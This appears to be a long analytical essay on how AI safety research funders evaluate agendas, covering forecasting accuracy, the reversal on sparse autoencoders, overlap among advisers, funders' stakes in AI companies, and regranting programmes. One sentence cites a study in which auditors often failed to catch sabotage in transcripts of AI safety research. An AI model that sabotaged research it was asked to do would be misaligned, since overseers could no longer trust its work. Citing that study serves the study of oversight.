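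The researchers sided with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. The chance figure is that high because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The researchers therefore had little common signal to pool, but they did share at least one bias. In pairs where the more mathematically complex idea had done worse, its complexity often misled them into choosing it. An alignment funder whose advisers are impressed by difficult mathematics could make the same mistake, and consulting more such advisers would not help.

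Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether ratings of research ideas predict ratings of the finished projects. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea on a topic of their choice. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a 2024 language model had written the other 24. Reviewers rated the ideas on a ten-point scale before the work began. The researchers then spent about 100 hours on each project, and reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated the results on the same scale.

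Once there were results to review, the average overall rating of the human ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0, and that of the AI ideas fell from 5.4 to 3.4. The initial preference for the AI ideas disappeared, and the human ideas came out ahead by a margin that could be due to chance. Collecting more reviews beforehand would only have made the AI ideas' initial advantage look more certain.

Within each group, early ratings barely predicted which projects would do well. The correlation between overall ratings before and after the projects were carried out was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger. With only 19 human ideas, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Noise in the ratings also weakens the measured correlation. If both sets of ratings have a reliability of around 0.6, like the small-group averages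 in studies of grant review, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of only about 0.6.

The reviewers' comments suggest why ratings changed. Before the work began, many reviewers judged how good the project would be if the method succeeded. One wrote that it would make a solid paper if the experiments went well, and that there might be no paper if they didn't. Afterwards, reviewers looked at performance and noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and weak measures of success. A grantmaker could guard against assuming success by estimating separately how likely a method is to work and how valuable it would be if it did.

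Si and colleagues studied prompting techniques that one person could try within three months, and Wen's team compared methods on benchmarks. AI safety research may be no easier to predict. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that researchers and leading AI models often failed to predict the results of six AI safety experiments, even though the researchers included the people running them.

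### How sparse autoencoders lost their standing

A whole line of work can also lose favour after tests on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders are tools for studying the inside of a language model. They learn a set of directions in the model's internal activity, each meant to correspond to one concept, and describe the activity at any moment as a combination of a few of them. According to agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, interpretability researchers were very excited about the method in 2023 and especially in 2024.

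Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had put much of their effort into the method. They reasoned that if it would ever help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, it should already make something new possible. So they tested whether it could help recognise prompts from users with harmful intentions, including prompts disguised in ways absent from the training examples. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity.

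The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single concept from the autoencoder's dictionary could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 concepts could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had expected the autoencoder to have an advantage on these prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

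In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving lower priority to fundamental work on sparse autoencoders, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. Smith and colleagues thought their own results were too weak to justify this alone, but other negative results had appeared at about the same time. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simple baselines could match the method on tasks where it had first looked promising. The two sets of results are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

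Most of the evidence since then has been unfavourable. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his DeepMind team had stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models and now chose work that it could check on practical tasks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), none of whom wrote either of the 2025 papers, built an artificial test with known true features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. On standard tests with real models, autoencoders with some parts left random did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

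The method still has defenders, including agarriga, who calls the turn against it an overcorrection. The DeepMind team itself found it useful for spotting faults in datasets, and warned that it is very hard to distinguish fundamental flaws from ones that later versions could fix. The reversal also does not prove that the earlier investment was a mistake. Smith and colleagues write that the investment made most sense when the method might have transformed the field, and a bet with a small chance of a very large benefit can be reasonable even if it fails.

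A funder who asked more interpretability researchers for their opinion in 2024 would mostly have heard more enthusiasm. Comparing sparse autoencoders with a simpler method, the linear probe, was much more informative. A funder could have asked for a forecast of how likely sparse autoencoders were to beat a linear probe on some practical safety task within two years. Measured performance can settle that question without anyone's opinion of whether the work is "very good".

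The episode also supports spending some money on unfashionable methods. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described probes as a simple, boring technique that works, and argued for "a portfolio of different things" to build confidence that systems are safe. This correction came quickly because researchers could test sparse autoencoders against linear probes on existing models. Agent foundations has no equivalent point of comparison, so funders who overrate or underrate it may do so for much longer.

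### Forecasts by AI systems

Language models can now predict some research results better than the experts in Wen's study did. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and let it search older papers. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs the experts had judged, while the experts were right on 22. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77% of the time. It was also right on 64% of 33 unpublished ideas. But each of those was paired with an established method, so always picking the established method might also have done well if most of the new ideas failed.

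The scoring was stricter for the models than for the experts. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were correct. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a model guessing at random both times would therefore score 25%. So the 52% that GPT-4.1 scored before training may not be random guessing, although Wen's team describes it that way.

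Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model on results from public leaderboards. It reached 77% on language tasks, compared with 61% for GPT-5. On tasks from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, none of the models they tested reached 50%. That test was harder partly because it included ideas with nearly equal results. But the trained model also lost most of its lead over GPT-5, so a forecaster trained on ordinary machine learning may lose much of its advantage when used on alignment.

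Models released in 2026 have improved at such forecasts without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked five of them how much each of 269 proposed changes would improve or worsen a small machine learning system. The best model correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time. In the table, R² is the share of variation that predictions and results have in common. The last column is calculated from the other two.

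| Model | R² | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The last column shows the average gain a funder should expect when a model predicts a certain gain. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1, for example, the actual gain averaged about 0.8. For a funder's purposes, all five models shrank their predictions towards the average too little. Bansal and colleagues conclude from the middle column that every model underestimates large changes, but any sensible forecaster with imperfect information does this, because shrinkage makes predictions of large changes smaller.

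*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can design good experiments. In eight research tasks, a model or a human expert decided what to try, and a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result with less than half the computing time. Models that predict the scores of individual experiments have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

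Each of these tasks came with a problem to solve and a quick, accurate measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the measure in four tasks, the two models they tested needed roughly twice as much computing time to get the same results, though with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. The benchmark does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. An alignment funder has to choose between problems, and has no accurate measure of progress on most of them.

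### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Averaging forecasts from several models helps a funder less if the models tend to make the same errors. The panels of 9 and 21 AI judges described earlier each provided less information than three independent judges would.

Those judges were assessing text and product data, and their errors may overlap more or less when they forecast research. Bansal and colleagues give one example of a joint error. GPT-6 Astra proposed a change to a system that identifies dog breeds, expecting the change to make it worse. Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 also predicted harm, but the change produced a large improvement. In another example, Opus 5.5 predicted the wrong direction and Kimi K3 predicted the right one, so even a weak model can sometimes correct a strong one. Two examples cannot show how often models share errors or correct each other. All five models predicted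 smaller changes than actually occurred, but this doesn't show how often either happens, because five forecasters with independent errors would do the same if each shrank its estimates.

Adding a model to a group of human advisers may be more useful than adding it to a group of other models. Mathematical complexity misled the experts in Wen and colleagues' study but not the trained system, which suggests the two make partly different mistakes. Bansal's team also found no sign that models favoured their own ideas, which is reassuring if applicants write proposals with the same models that assess them. But language models learn about alignment largely from what people in the field have written, so they may repeat the prevailing view on questions of framing.

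### How much better forecasts would change the split

Calibration training can stop a funder from taking scores at face value. But in the two-agenda example it would leave the right split at 69/31, because it adds no information about which agenda is better. According to Open Philanthropy's 2022 figures, its staff already had little calibration error, at least when forecasting milestones. Nobody knows whether they are as well calibrated about the value of whole agendas, because there are no outcomes to check those judgments against.

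AI forecasts could give funders more information. Suppose a model could judge alignment agendas as well as Opus 5.5 predicts small machine learning experiments, with a reliability of 0.49. A funder who relied on that model alone should split the money 73/27 between agendas scored +1 and −1. If the funder combined the model's forecasts with those of human evaluators whose reliability is 0.4, and their errors were independent, the combined reliability would be 0.62 and the split would be 78/22. Even this optimistic case justifies funding both agendas, and any errors the model shares with the evaluators would move the split closer to even.

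Forecasts from models will probably help most within empirical agendas, where they can guide the choice of experiments and researchers soon learn whether they were right. These forecasts are improving quickly and could reduce the number of projects a funder has to support within one agenda. They are much less useful for deciding whether control or agent foundations addresses the real problem.

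## How far alignment funders rely on the same advisers

Alignment funders have few people to ask for a second opinion. If several funders consult the same people, or people who learned the subject from one another, they can all back the wrong agenda while each believes it has checked its judgment. Some funders publish their evaluators' names, so it is possible to count part of the overlap, but it is much harder to find out whether the evaluators make the same mistakes.

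### What researchers disagree about

Surveys give only a rough picture of which research the field believes in. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 (38%) replied. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was about 30%, but answers covered nearly the whole range. The survey is weak evidence of opinion today, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Still, grantmakers at opposite ends of that range would probably fund very different research.

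In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, surveyed 53 specialists on 105 areas of AI reliability and security research and ranked the areas by promise. The ranking is useful for finding what the group favours overall, but less useful to a funder worried about shared bias, because an area in the middle may have had middling marks from everyone, or top marks from half the respondents and very low ones from the rest.

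Individual researchers can disagree sharply. In the forum thread *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun complained that jobs and funding push safety researchers away from ambitious problems, and praised people who had pursued such problems without success. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a group that works on AI control, replied that he was glad people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work. But he thought that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a network performs, had probably been bad for the field overall, because its researchers could have done something better. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability work at Google DeepMind, has had a budget from Manifund to make grants. A funder who consulted only Shlegeris would get a very different impression of mechanistic interpretability from one who consulted only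 Nanda.

Together, funders' published advisers cover much of this range, but unevenly. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors choose whose recommendations to follow, has Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI among its evaluators. At the launch in July, its founder also hoped to recruit Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*), but neither was on the list of confirmed evaluators in November. Manifund has given budgets to several scientists at AI companies, including Nanda and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez. An agenda that appeals mainly to people inside the companies may therefore do better at Manifund, which has much less money to give.

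### Who appears on more than one list

Five funders or platforms have named at least some of the people who judge or advise on their grants. The table counts the nine recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the 15 past or present regrantors named in Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, the evaluators and advisers Manifund lists for Lightcone Commons and Schmidt Sciences, and the first three reviewers for grantmaking.ai, which distributed $1 million in 2026.

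| List | People named | Also on another list |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund recommenders, 2025 | 9 | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons evaluators, November 2026 | 15 | 3 |
| Manifund regrantors, past and present | 15 | 4 |
| grantmaking.ai's first reviewers, 2026 | 3 | 3 |
| Schmidt Sciences advisory board, November 2026 | 5 | 0 |

The lists have 47 places filled by 41 people, six of whom appear twice. Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, evaluate for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, evaluates for Lightcone and has been a Manifund regrantor. Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch reviewed for grantmaking.ai and have been Manifund regrantors, which is hardly surprising, since Manifund houses grantmaking.ai. Without grantmaking.ai, only three of the 41 people would appear twice.

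The overlap is smaller than complaints about a closed circle might suggest, but some of it is missing from the count. Three of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders in 2025 chose to stay anonymous, and the lists leave out people's other jobs. Nobody on Schmidt's five-member board appears on another list, but one member, JueYan Zhang, runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and another, Ajeya Cotra, used to direct AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving.

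People also move from one funder to another. Bergal, Zhang and four colleagues wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's report on the 327 grants it paid between January 2022 and April 2023. Two of the six, Oliver Habryka and Caleb Parikh, now evaluate for Lightcone Commons, and a third, Thomas Larsen, has been a Manifund regrantor. Adding the report's authors as a sixth list raises the number of people who appear twice from six to nine. Mowshowitz mentions in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he has taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process four times, which a count from a single year would not show.

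Funders often want to recruit the same advisers. Of the ten people Habryka hoped to add to Lightcone Commons, three (Cotra, Leech and Ngo) also appear on other funders' lists. Manifund, by contrast, tries to avoid overlap. Its 2026 wish list leans towards people who have no other good way to make grants, and only two of the 34 names on it, Habryka and Ngo, are Lightcone evaluators. But the list has only one name in its category for people who would connect Manifund to other fields, countries or age groups.

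Together, the five organisations account for only about 7% of the money that funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. The judgment of Coefficient Giving's staff matters far more, and 43 of them work on its AI-focused grantmaking teams. Advisers can also influence its grants before anyone applies. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* explains that the funder consulted its technical advisers when it drew up the list of eligible research areas for a call for proposals worth roughly $40 million. A researcher whose agenda didn't fit the list might never have submitted a proposal for review.

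Donors overlap too. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both give through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and Moskovitz is also Coefficient's main funder. In his case the overlap probably makes decisions more diverse, because people outside Coefficient decide how to spend some of his money. But he and Tallinn still choose which evaluators to trust, and if they both trust people who frame alignment the same way, having many evaluators will not help much.

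### Shared names and shared mistakes

Overlap suggests that two panels' errors are correlated, but it is a poor measure of how strongly. Suppose one panel has 12 judges, another has 15, and two people sit on both, as with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 panel and Lightcone Commons' 2026 panel. If each panel averages its members' scores and all the judges' errors are independent, the two shared members produce a correlation of 2/√(12 × 15), or about 0.15, between the panels' errors.

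Now suppose the judges share a bias with a variance of 0.5 and have noise with a variance of 1, as in the example of five advisers. The correlation between the panels' errors is then about 0.87 even if nobody sits on both, and the two shared members raise it only to 0.89. So a funder could remove every duplicate name and still have two panels that make nearly the same mistakes. Differences in training and framing matter much more than whether the panels share members.

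The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels disagree in practice. The fund uses separate recommenders for its special tracks on freedom and fairness. In the 2025 round, 33 of the 88 recommended grants got money from only one of the three panels, and nine got money from all three. These counts exclude additional money that an algorithm allocated using the average of everyone's inputs. The Freedom panel recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, an organisation that supports research on intelligence across biological, social and artificial systems, while the Main panel recommended $12,000. Some of these differences may not be disagreements, because a panel can pass over a project whose needs another panel has already covered. The fund also chose the panels for their different values. Still, judges who all thought alike would probably not produce this pattern.

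Other features of the system push evaluators towards agreement. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai, and encourages its evaluators to debate one another. Importing applications saves applicants a good deal of work, and debate helps evaluators catch factual mistakes. But when applications are shared, several funders may read the same account of a project, so a misleading one can mislead them all.

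Follow-on funding can create a similar problem. Past Manifund regrantors Abramovitch, Kidd, Hubinger and Rachel Weinberg all made early grants to Timaeus, an interpretability group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later recommended $276,000 for it. Timaeus's director, Jesse Hoogland, has since co-founded Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. The regrantors may have spotted a talented team before anyone else, but if later funders share their framing, or treat the early grants as a recommendation, the later support does not independently confirm the first decision.

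FAR.AI, a safety research group, describes support from several funders as a strong vote of confidence in its agenda. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Having five funders makes FAR.AI safer if one withdraws, but if their errors correlated at one third, their approvals would be worth only about two independent ones as evidence about its research. FAR.AI is also one of nine organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's operators invited in 2026 to give non-binding opinions on contested grants. Of the four organisations whose names have been published, three, including FAR.AI, received grants from the fund in 2025.

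### Two early grants and one circle of advisers

Grants to MIRI show how much can depend on who gives the advice. Open Philanthropy gave it a small grant in 2016 after poor reviews and a much larger one in 2017, largely because of a single enthusiastic review. In 2020 MIRI received about $7.7 million over two years, an amount determined by a committee that Open Philanthropy had set up for effective altruism organisations. Different people's judgment was decisive each time, but MIRI's work was also changing, and nobody can yet tell which judgment was closest to the truth.

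Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of the advisers who reviewed MIRI, were soon connected to a much larger grant. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant page disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It added that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

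Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from the partnership, including a chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, rather than from the research the grant would fund. The decision therefore depended heavily on its view of the people who ran OpenAI. Friends and colleagues know more about such people than a stranger does, but they may also find it harder to imagine the partnership going badly. Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI, so readers could discount its judgment, but they still had no assessment from someone without those ties.

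Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and several colleagues started Anthropic. None of this proves the advice was biased. In 2016 and 2017 few people knew both machine learning and the arguments about AI risk, and most of them knew each other. A rule against personal ties would have excluded some of the best-informed advisers available. Open Philanthropy could instead have asked someone without such ties to write the case against the OpenAI grant.

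### Funders with a stake in AI companies

Financial ties can affect funders' budgets as well as their views. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that both men's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its programme on AI resilience. Funders expect much of the new money to come from employees of these companies.

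Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warned before Anthropic's listing that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations. If half of a funder's assets are AI shares and the shares fall by 80%, the funder loses 40% of its assets. Other funders with similar holdings will lose money at the same time, so a grantee with five such funders could have all of them cut back in the same month. One commenter on Chen's questions reported Claude, Anthropic's model, as estimating a 10% chance of a crash this large within two years, and would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might not matter much, because safety funding could be worth less if AI had stalled. That would be true if a crash in share prices meant slower progress, but companies can lose most of their value to competition while the technology keeps advancing.

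The effect on funders' views is harder to establish. Someone who owns Anthropic shares may find it easier to believe that AI companies' own safety methods will work, or that a halt to AI development would be a mistake. People may also invest in Anthropic because they already trust its approach. Whether the investment or the trust came first makes little difference to a grantee who disagrees with that approach.

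Tallinn is a counterexample to any simple version of this worry. His published priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, several of which could reduce the value of an AI company. His case shows that an investment is a poor guide to what a particular donor will fund, though it doesn't show that most investors can keep their views separate from their holdings.

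Some funders have tried to separate their grantmaking from their financial interests in AI companies. By 2025, Moskovitz had moved much of his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it and Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) will by default give the Against Malaria Foundation the shares they get when they invest in AI or biosecurity companies. Coefficient said this would keep its AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. According to the Against Malaria Foundation, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

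Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and says that no single donor dominates its pooled fund. Its rule would exclude most of the expected windfall from Anthropic. Manifund is moving in the opposite direction. Six of the 34 people on its wish list work at Anthropic, and it wants to try letting AI company employees fund part of the budgets they make grants from. Manifund values their expertise, and they do know things about current models that outsiders don't, but they would also be judging research that could embarrass their employer.

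None of these rules deals with the most basic dependence, which is on Anthropic's share price. A donor who gives away all their Anthropic shares no longer profits personally when the price rises, but a charity that holds them still has a larger budget. The charity would protect its budget better by selling the shares and buying a wide range of other assets.

### One dominant funder or several

The expected windfall has revived an argument about whether new donors should give through Coefficient Giving or set up a separate funder. One view is that two organisations like Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice the size. At present, one programme officer's doubtful decision can determine whether a grantee survives, and often no other funder is large enough to take over. Grantees therefore plan around what Coefficient Giving will think. People in separate organisations may also hedge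 against each other's mistakes better than they would in one organisation under the same leaders.

Supporters of diversification cite the FTX Foundation as a warning against relying on any one institution, because its collapse in 2022 left many grantees without promised money. A second foundation would protect grantees less if its endowment consisted of AI shares. It could also fund a harmful project that Coefficient had rejected, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Supporters reply that they want perhaps a dozen large, professional funders who consult one another, rather than a hundred who act alone. People paid to advise new donors stand to gain if this view prevails, although that doesn't make it wrong.

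The main objection is that good grantmakers are scarce. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says the job needs subject expertise, an eye for talent and strategic judgment, and that too few people can do it. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers, partly due to difficulty hiring them, had held back its funding in that area for a year or two. He added that when his team looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to fund. If there are few such projects, a second funder might mostly compete for the same grants.

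New funders could also take staff from existing ones. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and by November Schmidt's website still listed no successor. Moving a grantmaker between funders doesn't increase the number of people judging proposals, though it may free that person from a superior's framing. Separate funders also have to read many of the same proposals, and two of them sometimes pay for the same grantee's need twice. Platforms that split the cost of a grant between donors can prevent the double payment, but the donors then all work from the same applications.

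It is unclear how much efficiency a large funder gains from its size. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give $40 million in 2026 with roughly one full-time employee, while Coefficient will have about one for every $13 million it gives. The smaller fund evidently doesn't need a large staff to make grants quickly, but nobody has compared the quality of the two funders' decisions.

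The two-agenda model gives a rough idea of what separate decisions are worth. A funder who acts on a single score with a reliability of 0.4 has an expected squared error of 0.60 in its estimate of an agenda's log value, after shrinkage. Now suppose a second funder of the same size scores the agendas separately, shrinks its own scores in the same way and spends its own money. The two together behave roughly like one funder whose estimate is the average of theirs, with an expected squared error of

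0.36 + 0.12 × (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two funders' errors. The first term is the part of an agenda's true value that shrinkage removes, and the second is the error that remains in the scores. The total is 0.48 if the funders' errors are independent and 0.60 if they are identical.

A single large funder could do nearly as well by consulting a second adviser. If the two advisers' errors have a correlation of one third, averaging their scores before shrinking lowers the figure to 0.50. Two separate funders with one adviser each beat this only if the correlation between their advisers' errors is below about one sixth. Exchanging scores before they decide would improve their chances, because they would then do as well as one funder with two advisers at the same correlation. A second funder is therefore useful mainly if it brings in people who think differently, which a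 foundation staffed by Coefficient's former employees might not do.

Coefficient itself wants more funders. Besides admitting to blind spots, it has said that when outside donors ask for advice, it can typically recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. If this is right, new donors could do a lot of good by taking that advice. In October 2026, Coefficient appointed a managing director to expand its advisory work. But donors who follow its recommendations add money without adding independent judgment. They might save projects that Coefficient likes and cannot pay for, but they would not help an agenda that its staff have misjudged.

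## Regranting, in which individuals decide alone

A donor who wants judgments that differ from Coefficient Giving's can look for them without founding a second large institution. One way is regranting, which gives several people separate budgets so that a project has to persuade only one of them. An unpopular agenda has a better chance under this system than under a vote, but only if some regrantor disagrees with the prevailing view and is willing to fund it.

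### How a regrant happens

The two best-documented programmes in AI safety are the one the FTX Future Fund ran in 2022 and the one Manifund has run since 2023. Both work roughly like this:

1. Donors give money to the host, the organisation that runs the programme. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its costs and lets them nominate regrantors of their own.
2. The host chooses the regrantors. Manifund (2025) looks for people who spot good projects early, have about five hours a month to spare, and know places, subjects or organisations that other funders miss. It mostly avoids people who can already direct other money.
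3. Each regrantor gets a budget. The Future Fund's budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars and lapsed after six months. Manifund's have mostly been between $50,000 and $400,000.
4. The regrantor finds a project and decides how much to give. Manifund publishes the amount, the names and the regrantor's reasons. The Future Fund did not publish a list of its regrantors.
5. The host checks the grant. The Future Fund looked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason, but promises to defer strongly to regrantors and to look harder at grants to their own projects.
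6. The host pays the grantee, which can take Manifund less than a week from the recommendation.
7. Regrantors whose choices look good get more to spend.

The main danger of letting any one person approve a grant is that the most mistaken optimist decides. The check in the fifth step guards against this. The last step depends on who judges the regrantors' choices, and when. Manifund raised the budgets of Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch by $50,000 each within about a month of its launch, according to its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. No grant could have shown results by then, so the reward reflected Manifund's own opinion of the grants. Abramovitch now leads a $500,000 fund on the platform. The Future Fund based part of its regrantors' pay on whether its own staff later chose to fund the same projects.

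### Speed, local knowledge and independence

Some of regranting's advantages, such as speed, don't depend on independent judgment. One Future Fund regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, so he could accept it before a law firm's offer expired. Fast grants would be just as useful even if every regrantor agreed with the fund's staff.

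Regrantors may also know applicants personally, which makes their judgments of people less noisy. A researcher who has supervised someone for months can judge their ability better than a stranger reading a proposal. But supervising someone doesn't reveal whether they are working on the right problem, and the supervisor may well have taught them to see the problem in a particular way.

Regranting can also free grantmakers from their institution's constraints, even when they share its views. Aidan O'Gara makes grants at Longview Philanthropy, which rarely considers anything under $200,000. Manifund gave him a separate budget, partly so that he could make small grants and grants that Longview might not want to endorse publicly.

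Regranting protects against a shared bias only if the regrantors think about alignment differently from one another and from the large funders. Choosing them from different countries and fields helps. So does the Future Fund's policy of being less willing to approve grants to organisations that similar funders already supported. Manifund's practice of turning successful grantees into regrantors probably weakens the protection, because earlier regrantors selected these people. At least three of its 2025 regrantors came from organisations or projects it had funded, and its 2026 wish list includes five more founders and researchers it funded early.

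Regrantors who decide alone can still ask others for advice. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a project on acausal interactions, in which agents who cannot communicate influence each other by predicting each other's reasoning. He wrote that he had asked several people he trusted a lot and heard only praise. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a safety group in Sydney, and described his view of it as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Most donors would want this kind of care, but it made the two men's judgments less independent than their separate budgets would lead one to expect.

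### The Future Fund's comparison

The Future Fund, which FTX's founders financed with money from their cryptocurrency exchange, set out in 2022 to test ways of giving away large sums. In its launch post, the fund announced a first group of 21 regrantors (Future Fund, 2022). It expected to leave out many of the people it most admired, because it preferred people without easy access to money. By mid-June it had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for them. The fund then compared their grants with grants from an open call for applications and those its staff had found (Future Fund, 2022).

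| Source of grants | Grants | Total | Average grant | AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31M | $185,000 | 60 ($11M) |
| Open call | 69 | $26M | $380,000 | 15 ($5M) |
| Staff | 25 | $73M | $2.9M | 1 ($5M) |

The staff were most enthusiastic about regranting. They thought most regrants were opportunities they would not otherwise have known about, and about as good as their other grants. The open call drew over 1,700 applications, mostly from people already in the staff's circles, and took roughly twice as long as the staff had hoped. The staff expected the best staff-led grants to be funded anyway.

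Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. That figure leaves out the regrantors' own time, as one commenter suspected, and it doesn't measure how much good the grants did. The open call also produced at least one grant of the kind regranting is supposed to find. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, got $1.5 million for alignment theory, and the staff listed him among the applicants they might not otherwise have considered.

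The fund's staff would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, measured in dollars, without giving the regrantors any special deference. The fund offered this figure as reassurance about waste, but it is also the most informative one for a donor worried about shared bias, because it means that regranting mostly found projects the staff liked once they saw them. Only about $6 million went to projects where the decision may have depended on a regrantor's judgment.

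The 80% is a share of dollars, however, so it depends little on the smaller grants. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million of the $31 million, while the 110 grants under $50,000 came to only $2 million. Even if the staff had disagreed with all 110, the figure would have changed by about six percentage points. A percentage of dollars is therefore a poor measure of independent judgment if such judgment is most useful in giving unknown people a first chance.

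More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, although their budgets were due to lapse. The effective number of judges was therefore well below the number of people invited, and any errors the judges shared would reduce it further.

The programme could have produced much better evidence. The fund had partly randomised who took part, and some people could recommend grants but had no budget. A commenter pointed out that the fund could therefore estimate which kinds of grantmaker choose better projects, if it assessed the results a few years later. The fund planned a systematic review after the trial ended in the autumn. FTX collapsed that November, before any review appeared, so the only comparison consists of the staff's early impressions and covers less than four months.

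### Manifund's grants since 2023

Manifund began with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants by June 2026, giving $5.1 million to 201 projects. About $2 million of this came from the 2025 budgets, which paid for 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026. Roughly half of those were for $5,000 or less. The eight projects that received the most were:

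| Project | What it does | Amount | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Studies how to handle the transition to superintelligence | $365,000 | 5 |
| Lyptus Research | Carries out safety research in Sydney | $150,000 | 1 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the LessWrong forum and an events venue | $135,000 | 4 |
| Apart Research | Helps newcomers do and publish safety research | $115,000 | 4 |
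| A feature film | Tells a cautionary story about humans losing influence to AI | $100,000 | 2 |
| AI Digest | Makes interactive explainers and demonstrations | $97,000 | 4 |
| Acausal research | Tries to keep AI systems from mishandling acausal interactions | $80,000 | 3 |
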